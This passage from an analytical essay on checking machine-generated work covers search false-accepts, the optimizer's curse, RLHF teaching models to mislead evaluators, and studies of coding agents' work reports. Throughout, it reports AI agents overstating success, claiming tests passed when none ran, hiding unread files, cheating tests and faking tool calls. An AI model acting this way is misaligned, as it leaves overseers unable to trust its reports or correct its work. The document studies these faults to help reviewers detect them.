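where a is the chance that an attempt is correct, f is again the chance that a wrong one passes, and r is the proportion of all attempts that pass. Let f be 1%, and assume that correct answers always pass. If half of all attempts pass, only about 1% of the passing answers are wrong. If one attempt in 50 passes, about half of them are wrong. A reviewer should therefore want to know how many attempts failed before the one she is looking at, and a work report that mentions only the success leaves this out.

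False accepts also do harm. If a working program gains 1 point and a faulty one that passes the check loses 4, a program is worth using only if it is at least 80% likely to work. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. When the penalty for faulty programs was high enough, the best number was zero.

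Those models are now old, the tasks were short, and most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The false-accept rate also rose steeply for one model and slowly for others, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to newer models too unless the check never passes a wrong answer. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to never passing a wrong one, so a machine can safely keep trying until its proof passes.

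In newer experiments, the share of correct answers selected depended heavily on the check's accuracy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each, and a check picked one answer to each question. With a perfect check, 77% of the picked answers were right, compared with 21% when picking at random. Reversing 10% of the perfect check's verdicts lowered that 77% to 53%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%. A check that looked only at whether the answer was in the right format did no better than picking at random.

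Better checks can prevent many wrong choices. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a trained checker for a number puzzle called Countdown. Picking the most common of 32 answers led to the wrong choice 24.7% of the time, and using the checker reduced this to 3.1%.

How a check is built can matter as much as which model does the checking. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two ways for an AI model to check proofs from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The researchers set both to reject no more than about 5% of sound proofs. In the first, the model voted 16 times on each proof as a whole. At least two of the 100 sound proofs used to set the threshold got 16 votes for rejection, so the threshold had to be higher than 16. No proof could get that many votes, so the check passed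 all 58 flawed proofs. In the second, the model voted on specific errors it had been asked to consider, and the check rejected 45 of the 58 flawed proofs and two of 50 sound ones.

Stroebl and colleagues could measure the false accepts only because the hidden tests were not used to choose the programs. An engineer can do the same by withholding some tests from the search. But if she sends a design back each time it fails one of them, the search will gradually adapt to those tests too.

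### Choosing the highest score

Many searches score every candidate and submit the highest-scoring one. Each score is the design's real quality plus an error, so the winner tends to be a design whose error raised its score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that the winner's real quality can fall substantially below its score.

Suppose the lowest natural frequency of every candidate for NASA's mirror bracket is really 98.5 Hz, so that they all just miss the 100 Hz requirement. Suppose also that the errors in the simulation follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 Hz. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of n such errors, in standard deviations:

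(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This comes to 1.54 for ten candidates, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.87 for a million. The winning bracket would have a simulated frequency of about 100.0 Hz, 101.7 Hz or 103.4 Hz respectively, though it is no better than the others. The last figure is above the 103.1 Hz threshold that would guard against a 3% error in a single bracket, so a safety margin wide enough for one design may be too narrow for the winner of a large search.

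But candidates usually differ in quality, and then searching harder still helps. If quality and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, half of the winner's lead over the average is real. The winner among 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 points above average and is 2.3 points better. The winner among a million scores 6.9 points above and is 3.4 points better, so it is a better design even though its score is more exaggerated. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a *Correction* to their original figures that the problem is smaller still when the options are far apart in true value.

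Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the scores with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". With normal distributions, the engineer would multiply each candidate's lead over the average by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

In this example she would halve it. If simulations are less accurate for unusual shapes, she would reduce those shapes' scores more, and a familiar design might have the highest score instead.

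This works less well if errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one simulation in 10,000 breaks and adds anything up to 1,000 points to the score. In a search of 1,000 candidates, there is a 90% chance that no simulation breaks, and the winner is then 2.3 points better than average, as before. In a search of a million, about 100 simulations break. The winner will almost certainly be the design whose broken simulation added the most points. On average, that bracket will be hardly better than one chosen at random, and worse than the winner of the smaller search.

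*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors in a score are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, raising the required score eventually brings the expected quality of the designs that pass back down to the average for all designs. If the errors' tail is instead light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising. The researchers tested two programs that score a language model's answers, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, but they doubt that error and quality are independent in practice.

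They also note that limiting the score can prevent the worst outcome. If the engineer treats all scores more than 5 points above average as equal, about 200 designs with working simulations tie with the 100 with broken ones. A random choice among them then avoids a design with a broken simulation two times out of three.

### Predicted and robot-made materials

Researchers have tried to make some of the materials that large searches predicted. The search programs calculate the energy of possible crystals and count a compound as stable if no combination of other compounds of the same elements has lower energy. Three public databases now each list around 100,000 compounds predicted to be stable. Google DeepMind, which developed the crystal-prediction program GNoME, has a similar database.

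In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues introduced A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They chose 58 predicted compounds from one of the public databases, cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's database, and reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds.

Another group, Leeman and colleagues, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 compounds were new. The predictions were for ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share the same positions. To tell the two apart from a powder's X-ray pattern, researchers have to fit both an ordered and a disordered model to it. Leeman's group thought that about two thirds of the compounds were more likely to be known disordered ones, and that most of the rest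 had also been reported before.

In an *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged concerns about how they had identified the structures and about their claims of novelty. They revised the count to 36 successes out of 57. They explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, and that they had counted partly disordered versions as successes. The corrected title refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". Much of the dispute was therefore about what counted as a success. A-Lab succeeded 63% of the time by its developers' definition, but if a compound had to be new to science to count, and Leeman's group was right, it never succeeded.

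Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, set a stricter standard from the start. They tried to make 34 compounds from the public databases by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc, and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 met that standard. Another three formed the predicted structure, but two were already known and the third was closely related to a known compound. Ten formed disordered versions, and 11 separated into other substances. Some of the compounds that failed might still form by another method.

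The success rate depends heavily on where the candidates come from. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single well-understood chemical family. Another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, and none formed.

The scores can also contain large errors. One of the 34 compounds, Ti₂Pt₈Ge, was stable by 45 units of energy according to one database and unstable by 103 according to another. In a search of the first database alone, it would have looked like one of the most promising candidates, but its predicted structure did not form. A compound can look stable because a database is missing the substances it would break down into.

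A different kind of check would have helped. Di Gianluca and colleagues also report estimates from a program that uses only the chemical formula to calculate how likely a crystal is to be disordered. At least 14 of the 34 compounds had an estimated probability above 50%, and none of those formed the predicted structure. The six compounds that did form it all had probabilities of 20% or less. The sample is small, and the researchers had used the program to choose some of the compounds. The program also can't identify every failure, since several compounds it rated very unlikely to be disordered separated into mixtures.

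### Training on people's approval

In these examples the check was a calculation or a set of tests, but a search can also adapt to human judgement. Companies commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve some wrong answers, training can make similar wrong answers more common.

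In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and could run their own tests on the programs. The table gives the percentage of wrong outputs that they accepted.

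| Task and source of the training score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests for each task | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of all outputs, right or wrong, rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on general preferences.

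Suppose that, both before and after training, half of the model's programs are sound and evaluators accept 80% of those. The share of accepted programs that are sound would then fall from 73% before training to 63% afterwards.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model than on each from the untrained one, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first. One evaluator accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The trained question-answering model also gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

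Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came mainly from the flawed score rather than from training itself. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors, and the models were small even for 2024.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in an assistant trained on human feedback. More than 80% of its answers received the top rating, but it used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

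### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) apply this concern to AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next, more capable AI safe, and the results feed into an overall estimate of the risk. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

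They argue that such research is hard to judge because nobody can safely find out whether a powerful AI is dangerous by releasing it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, and people are often wrong about what it implies. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Some concentration happens in any review. Suppose a body of research contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Ten obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain, whoever wrote the research. What matters is how training changes the errors that go into the review:

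| Effect of training | Obvious errors made | Subtle errors made | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Removes most obvious errors | 10 | 100 | 91 |
| Turns most obvious errors into subtle ones | 10 | 190 | 172 |

In both of the lower rows, 99% of the remaining errors are subtle. The research gets slightly better if training only removes obvious errors, but much worse if training turns them into subtle ones. So even if Bowkis and colleagues are right that subtle errors become a larger share of the errors that remain, there are not necessarily more of them.

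Wen and colleagues' results look more like the bottom row, because their models were wrong about as often as before and people caught fewer of the errors. The models they trained on correctness mostly avoided this, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody has a reliable measure of correctness for the hardest safety questions. Human researchers also write to win reviewers' approval, and nobody has measured whether AI agents' errors are more concentrated than theirs.

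Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why human reviewers may miss errors. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the AI being tested. They may also use arguments that people can't follow, produce more work than people can review carefully, and make the same errors as each other. In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes like these. In AI safety, a mistaken estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone noticed.

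They accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. But they cite figures from AI companies showing that, on programming tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. An impossible task is the extreme case of the base-rate problem, because no candidate is sound and so everything that passes is a false accept.

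Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much reviewers miss by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers and another team try to find them with AI help. This would show which planted errors get through, but errors that arise through training may be different. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models, which nobody had trained to mislead.

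## What do machine-written summaries leave out or get wrong?

People without time to check a design themselves often rely on the machine's work report. That report can omit something they needed to know or describe a success that never happened. It can also mislead them by emphasizing certain true facts, or include a reason that played no part in the decision.

One short report can have all of these faults. Suppose a program searches 10,000 designs for NASA's mirror bracket and produces this report:

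> I examined 10,000 designs and selected number 7,212 for its curved ribs, which spread the load evenly. It weighs 0.19 kg and meets all six requirements.

The execution record is less reassuring than the summary. It shows that the program rejected 9,950 designs using quick rules about bolt holes, clearances and mass. The program started full simulations of the other 50, but ten crashed, leaving those designs without a score. It picked the lightest of the remaining 40 and never simulated the sideways shock on design 7,212.

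| Fault | Work report | Execution record |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No mention of crashes | Ten promising designs never got a score |
| False claim of success | "Meets all six requirements" | No simulation of the sideways shock |
| Misleading emphasis | "Examined 10,000 designs" | Full simulations of only 50 |
| Invented reason | Curved ribs spread the load | The program chose by mass alone |

Even if a summary is right that a design's ribs spread the load evenly, an engineer who reads it will assume that the program compared the candidate designs on that point, and she may not make the comparison herself.

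### When leaving something out is a fault

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much coding agents leave out of their final messages. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. The researchers matched each claim in an agent's final message to at most one action in the log. On average, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session.

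They also gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading or writing. They scored each list against the log from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The average score was 0.20, so a reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log.

Both figures depend heavily on length. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Since a claim can match only one action, a report of that length can't mention more than 4/59, or 6.8%, of the actions. Similarly, a list of four correct actions would score

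2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13

which is close to the median score of 0.14. An excellent four-sentence report would therefore do about as badly on these measures as a poor one. The share of actions left out was also only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

A summary has to leave things out, because a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log and nobody would read it. An omission becomes a fault when the missing fact would have changed what the reader did next and nothing in the report prompts her to ask about it. The bracket report didn't need to list 9,950 quick rejections, but it should have mentioned the ten crashes. One of those designs might have been the best, and an engineer who knew about the crashes would have run the simulations again.

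Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer to testing for this kind of omission. They had agents fix 37 bugs in Python projects and stopped each agent four times: after it investigated the bug, wrote a fix, tested it and assessed the remaining risks. Each time, a language model wrote questions about the state of the work, such as which attempts had failed. A model then answered them, once from the agent's reports and once from the full record.

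On 4,799 questions, the model scored 52.0% with the reports and 92.7% with the full record. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could supply the information but had left it out of their reports. After the last stage of 30 successful repairs, the gap between the scores with the reports and with the full record was still 34.8 points.

An agent working on the web framework Django found that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. Its reports didn't explain this, so someone supervising the agent would have had no reason to ask about it.

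Because many of the questions were about less important details, Xu and colleagues had two models independently pick out the questions that would matter to a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 questions that both models picked, the scores were 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the record. In a further simulation, they gave a model acting as supervisor one extra fact. Its next instruction changed 18.9 percentage points more often when the reports had left that fact out than when they had already conveyed it. This suggests that omissions can affect a supervisor's decisions, but no human supervisors took part.

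Reports can mention something without giving enough detail about it. Two people examined a sample of the missing information, and both estimated that more than half of it was of this kind. One report, for example, mentioned a test with a fake database program but not the two scripts involved or what each did. Adding brief mentions to such reports made no detectable difference. In a separate comparison, rewriting the reports at about the same length raised the score from 67% to 75%, though the model that rewrote them had access to the full record.

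### Claims of success

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents admit that they haven't finished a job. The researchers gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a collection of mathematical proofs, and planted defects in the files. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

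Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they reported and how often they missed the planted defects.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something in every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and didn't disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

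Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 622 (80.4%) had a misleading report. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents that admitted leaving files unread missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to check those files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review had missed more than half of the defects, and their users had no such warning.

Smyth and colleagues also required some agents to use subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each do part of the job. This increased the number of files read but didn't make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest.

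The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to all work. They counted the unread files directly from the logs, but used a language model to judge whether each report disclosed the gap.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports on ordinary work from SWE-chat and compared each with the conversation and actions before it. In 162 of them (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. They couldn't settle every claim, and they caution that the percentage isn't an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

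To find out what form such claims take, they separately analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of them. Users may notice that kind of error more easily than others, so the true share could be lower.

The agent had often done real work. In one session it merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. In another, an agent tested a plugin using a stand-in that took 19 milliseconds in place of the real program, then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

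Machine-written summaries can report work that was never done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had searched through the test files but never run a test. They also had a language model judge whether the logs supported each claim, and it judged 35.3% of the claims unsupported. But a person who checked 99 of the model's verdicts agreed with only 56% of them. Most of the disagreements arose because the model was too lenient, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the 35.3% figure.

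Training may encourage false claims. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may reward a convincing report when they can't tell whether the work was done. They didn't test this, but it fits Wen and colleagues' finding that training on people's approval made wrong answers more persuasive. It also fits Armstrong's argument that the criterion for a good summary can replace the real goal.

### True statements and invented reasons

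Misleading emphasis is harder to count, because every statement in the report may be accurate. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. They gave the builders two example cases for each task and tested the resulting agents on six cases the builders hadn't seen. Builders that had scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples produced agents that averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. A report that gave only the example score would be accurate but would badly mislead the reader about how well the agents worked.

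Reports can also make the work look tidier than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared each agent's report with both its original plan and its log. They calculated

index = (share of the reported steps found in the plan) − (share found in the log)

and counted only steps that appeared in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It then reads two files and edits one, but reports that it read, edited and tested. All three reported steps are in the plan and two of the three are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive number means that the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

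The median index was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, and was an estimated 0.77 higher in sessions that followed none of the plan than in sessions that followed all of it. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers built the measures, since a log with little variety will match both the plan and the report poorly. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report hardly changed the result. The result doesn't show that the agents intended to mislead anyone.

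The best-known evidence that models invent reasons for their answers comes from older models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), but they gave other reasons for their choices and didn't mention the pattern.

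Coding agents also present guesses about causes as facts. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user's program was playing no sound. A subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio, and the final report presented this as the established cause, although no test had isolated that component. Of the 339 challenged claims, 25 gave a cause that the evidence didn't establish.

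If an engineer asks a program after a search why it rejected a design, it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A score or rule that the program logged when it rejected the design is better evidence. If she suspects the program rejected the design because of its mass, she can also change how much mass counts in the search and see whether the result changes.

### Why the rates can't be compared

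The main results of these studies look like rival estimates of how bad work reports are, but they measure different things.

| Study | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that a report mentioned | 9.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Score on questions answered from reports | 52.0% |
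| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |

The percentage of reports that are unfaithful can be much higher than the percentage of claims that are. If 100 reports make five claims each and 37 of the reports contain a single false claim, then 37% of the reports but only 7.4% of the claims are unfaithful.

The rate of misleading reports also depends on which cases are counted. Smyth and colleagues' figure of 80.4% excludes runs in which the agent read something in every file. Across all runs, the rate is 55%, and it would probably be lower still on easier tasks.

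Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, as did Yang and colleagues, but studies of the same sessions can give unrelated numbers because omissions and false claims are separate faults. A report can mention only one action in eleven without making a false claim, or mention every action and misstate one of them.

### What developers admit

AI companies now report some of these problems in system cards, which are documents about a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise. OpenAI tested for misleading final messages on coding tasks, including false claims about what the model had done or checked. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed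 to disclose this ten times as often as Astra.

OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to produce dishonest reports, and ran the tests without its usual instructions against deception. The rates therefore don't apply to everyday use. They are better evidence that Astra improves on Sol than that Astra's reports are reliable.

Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Smyth and colleagues quote the company's admission that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A person who reads only a summary of other summaries may therefore be relying on claims that Opus 5 did not check.

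Smyth and colleagues also recount OpenAI's attempt to stop an earlier model, o3, from making false claims about its own actions. OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. It reported reducing the false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading report on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' tests.

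### Summaries of other people's work

A machine can also distort a text it did not write. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the evidence, as when "the treatment helped patients in this trial" becomes "the treatment helps patients".

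Most of the models overgeneralised even when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

The same mistake could easily spoil a summary of a design search. Suppose every rib thinner than 4.6 mm failed on a bracket that had to hold 1.35 kg. If the summary reduces this to "thin ribs fail", an engineer may rule out thin ribs on a bracket that only has to hold half the weight.

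These models are now old, and a newer test gave a better result. Anthropic asks a model to summarize the transcript of a finished coding job that contains failures a user would probably miss, such as tests that didn't pass. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to disclose the problems only 3.7% of the time. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and the failures were already in the transcript, whereas an agent reporting on its own work also has to keep track of what it never did, such as the files it didn't open.

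### What readers do with a report

People tend to rely on automatic aids instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it with a flight simulation in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Some volunteers had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events when it failed to alert them, and sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

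An engineer who relies on the bracket report will not look for crashes that it leaves out, and may accept that the bracket meets all six requirements without opening the simulation results.

There is some evidence that programmers read agents' output in this way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described checking samples and relying on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything, and a small study in which four engineers paid less attention as a task went on. They also cite experiments in which a display designed to help people find errors in an agent's work increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

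In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Participants classified reviews as positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations helped no more than showing how confident the AI was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

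A reviewer can become less useful by agreeing with the machine more often. Suppose 80 of 100 machine-generated designs are sound, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones. She accepts 64 sound and eight flawed designs, so 11% of what she accepts is flawed. If explanations raise those rates to 90% and 60%, she accepts 72 sound and 12 flawed designs, and the flawed share rises to 14%, though she might well feel that the explanations had helped.

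### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations do help in some cases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit, and accept its answer when checking takes too much effort.

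In tests with mazes, people were less likely to accept wrong answers on hard mazes if the explanation made the answer easy to check. A line drawn through the maze does this, because a line to the wrong exit has to cross a wall. On easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because people could already check the answer easily.

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that this explains why so many other experiments were disappointing. In their view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Even a full and accurate account of how the machine reached its answer may not do that. If a program shows which words led it to classify a review as positive, the reader still has to read the review to check the classification.

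A check is worth doing if it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose an engineer can expect to prevent $300 of losses by checking a bracket's sideways strength, but has to spend $600 of her time finding the right files. She will sensibly skip the check. If the report takes her straight to the result and reduces the cost to $50, the check becomes worthwhile.

For the bracket, the most useful report would list each of the six requirements with its simulation result, the design version tested and a link to the log. The entry for the sideways shock would be empty, and the engineer would see the problem in seconds. A list of unfinished simulations would show the ten crashes. The sentence about curved ribs wouldn't help her check anything.

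For code, Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that agents state which version they tested, under what conditions, where the evidence is and what remains unchecked. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports improve readers' decisions. Software can do some of the work of comparing claims with the records. A detector that Yang and colleagues built for this caught 87% of unfaithful claims, while the same model given a simple request caught 60%.

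All this depends on an accurate record, so the software that runs the agent should write it, not the agent. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which tests AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

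## Does checking a sample tell us enough about the rest?

At least 7% of METR's transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained faked tool calls, so someone who read 40 transcripts picked at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding some. Random checks are good at finding faults this common. Showing that a fault is rare takes many more checks, and a random sample will probably miss a flaw that occurs only once.

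### How many clean checks are enough?

Suppose a proportion p of a machine's designs is flawed. A design picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below p, an engineer needs a clean sample so large that she would get one at most 5% of the time if the rate were p or higher:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

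n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a flaw rate of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so she needs 299 clean checks. For 0.1% she needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the flaw rate gives nearly the same answers, so a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many checks. These numbers apply only if every check is clean. If the plan allows one flawed design in the sample, the 1% limit takes 473 checks instead of 299.

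The 95% describes how often the method would mislead her, not the chance that this batch is good. Suppose 99 of the machine's last 100 batches had a flaw rate of 1% and the other had no flaws. If she checked 299 items from each, about five in six of the samples with no flaws would come from the batches with a 1% flaw rate.

The formula also assumes that she notices every flaw in the designs she checks. If she catches only half of them, a design with a 1% chance of being flawed has a 0.5% chance of failing the check, and the number of clean checks needed rises from 299 to 598 (ln(0.05) / ln(0.995)). If reviewers can't see a certain kind of flaw at all, clean checks give them no information about it, however many they do.

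### One flaw among a million parts

Suppose a single design has a million parts, and one has a flaw that would destroy the whole thing. A random sample of 10,000 parts has a 1% chance of including the flawed part. To have a 95% chance, an engineer would have to check 950,000 parts.

If all 10,000 parts she checks are sound, she can be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below 0.03%, or about 300 parts in the million. That rate would be acceptable for a million light bulbs, because someone can replace 300 bad ones cheaply, but not for the parts of one aircraft if any flaw could bring it down.

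*Trusting What You Cannot See*, a 2026 paper on spot checks of an AI company's computations, gives an approximate formula for the chance of catching at least one of k bad items:

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

where π is the fraction checked. If customers check 1% of the items, they have a 1% chance of catching a single bad one, a 63% chance if there are 100, and a 95% chance if there are 299. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a producer who often cuts corners than at finding one freak mistake.

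Testing a program on more inputs has the same limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait on average over a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

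Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten this enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to one experimental program's failure rate as programmers removed its bugs. The curve implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to show up. Testing is feasible if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run them quickly. With one input a day in use and ten a second in testing, testing would take 1.3 years, but flight controls receive ten or more inputs every second in use.

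### Accepting a batch of bullets

Manufacturers have long relied on samples when they can tolerate a few bad items. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US military tested bullets this way in the Second World War. Each test meant firing a bullet, so testing them all would have left none to ship, but without any testing, faulty bullets could have failed in battle.

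A simple plan works like this:

1. The producer delivers a lot, a batch of similar items.
2. An inspector picks n items at random and tests them.
3. She accepts the whole lot if no more than c items fail, and otherwise rejects it.

One of the examples in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* has n = 52 and c = 3. If the lot is much larger than the sample, the binomial formula gives these chances of acceptance:

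| Defective items in the lot | Chance of accepting the lot |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 15% | 4% |

Lowering c makes the plan stricter, but the inspector will then reject more good lots unless she also changes n. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the customary compromise, a 5% chance of rejecting a lot whose quality is agreed to be good and a 10% chance of accepting one whose quality is agreed to be bad. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes some plans that save work by letting her decide after each item whether to accept the lot, reject it or test another item.

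### Auditing an election

An election audit has to establish who won, and it can do so without finding every miscounted vote. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe a method that keeps checking ballots until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough:

1. Officials keep the paper ballots safe and list how many are in each box.
2. Auditors obtain the machine's reading of every ballot and confirm that the readings add up to the announced totals.
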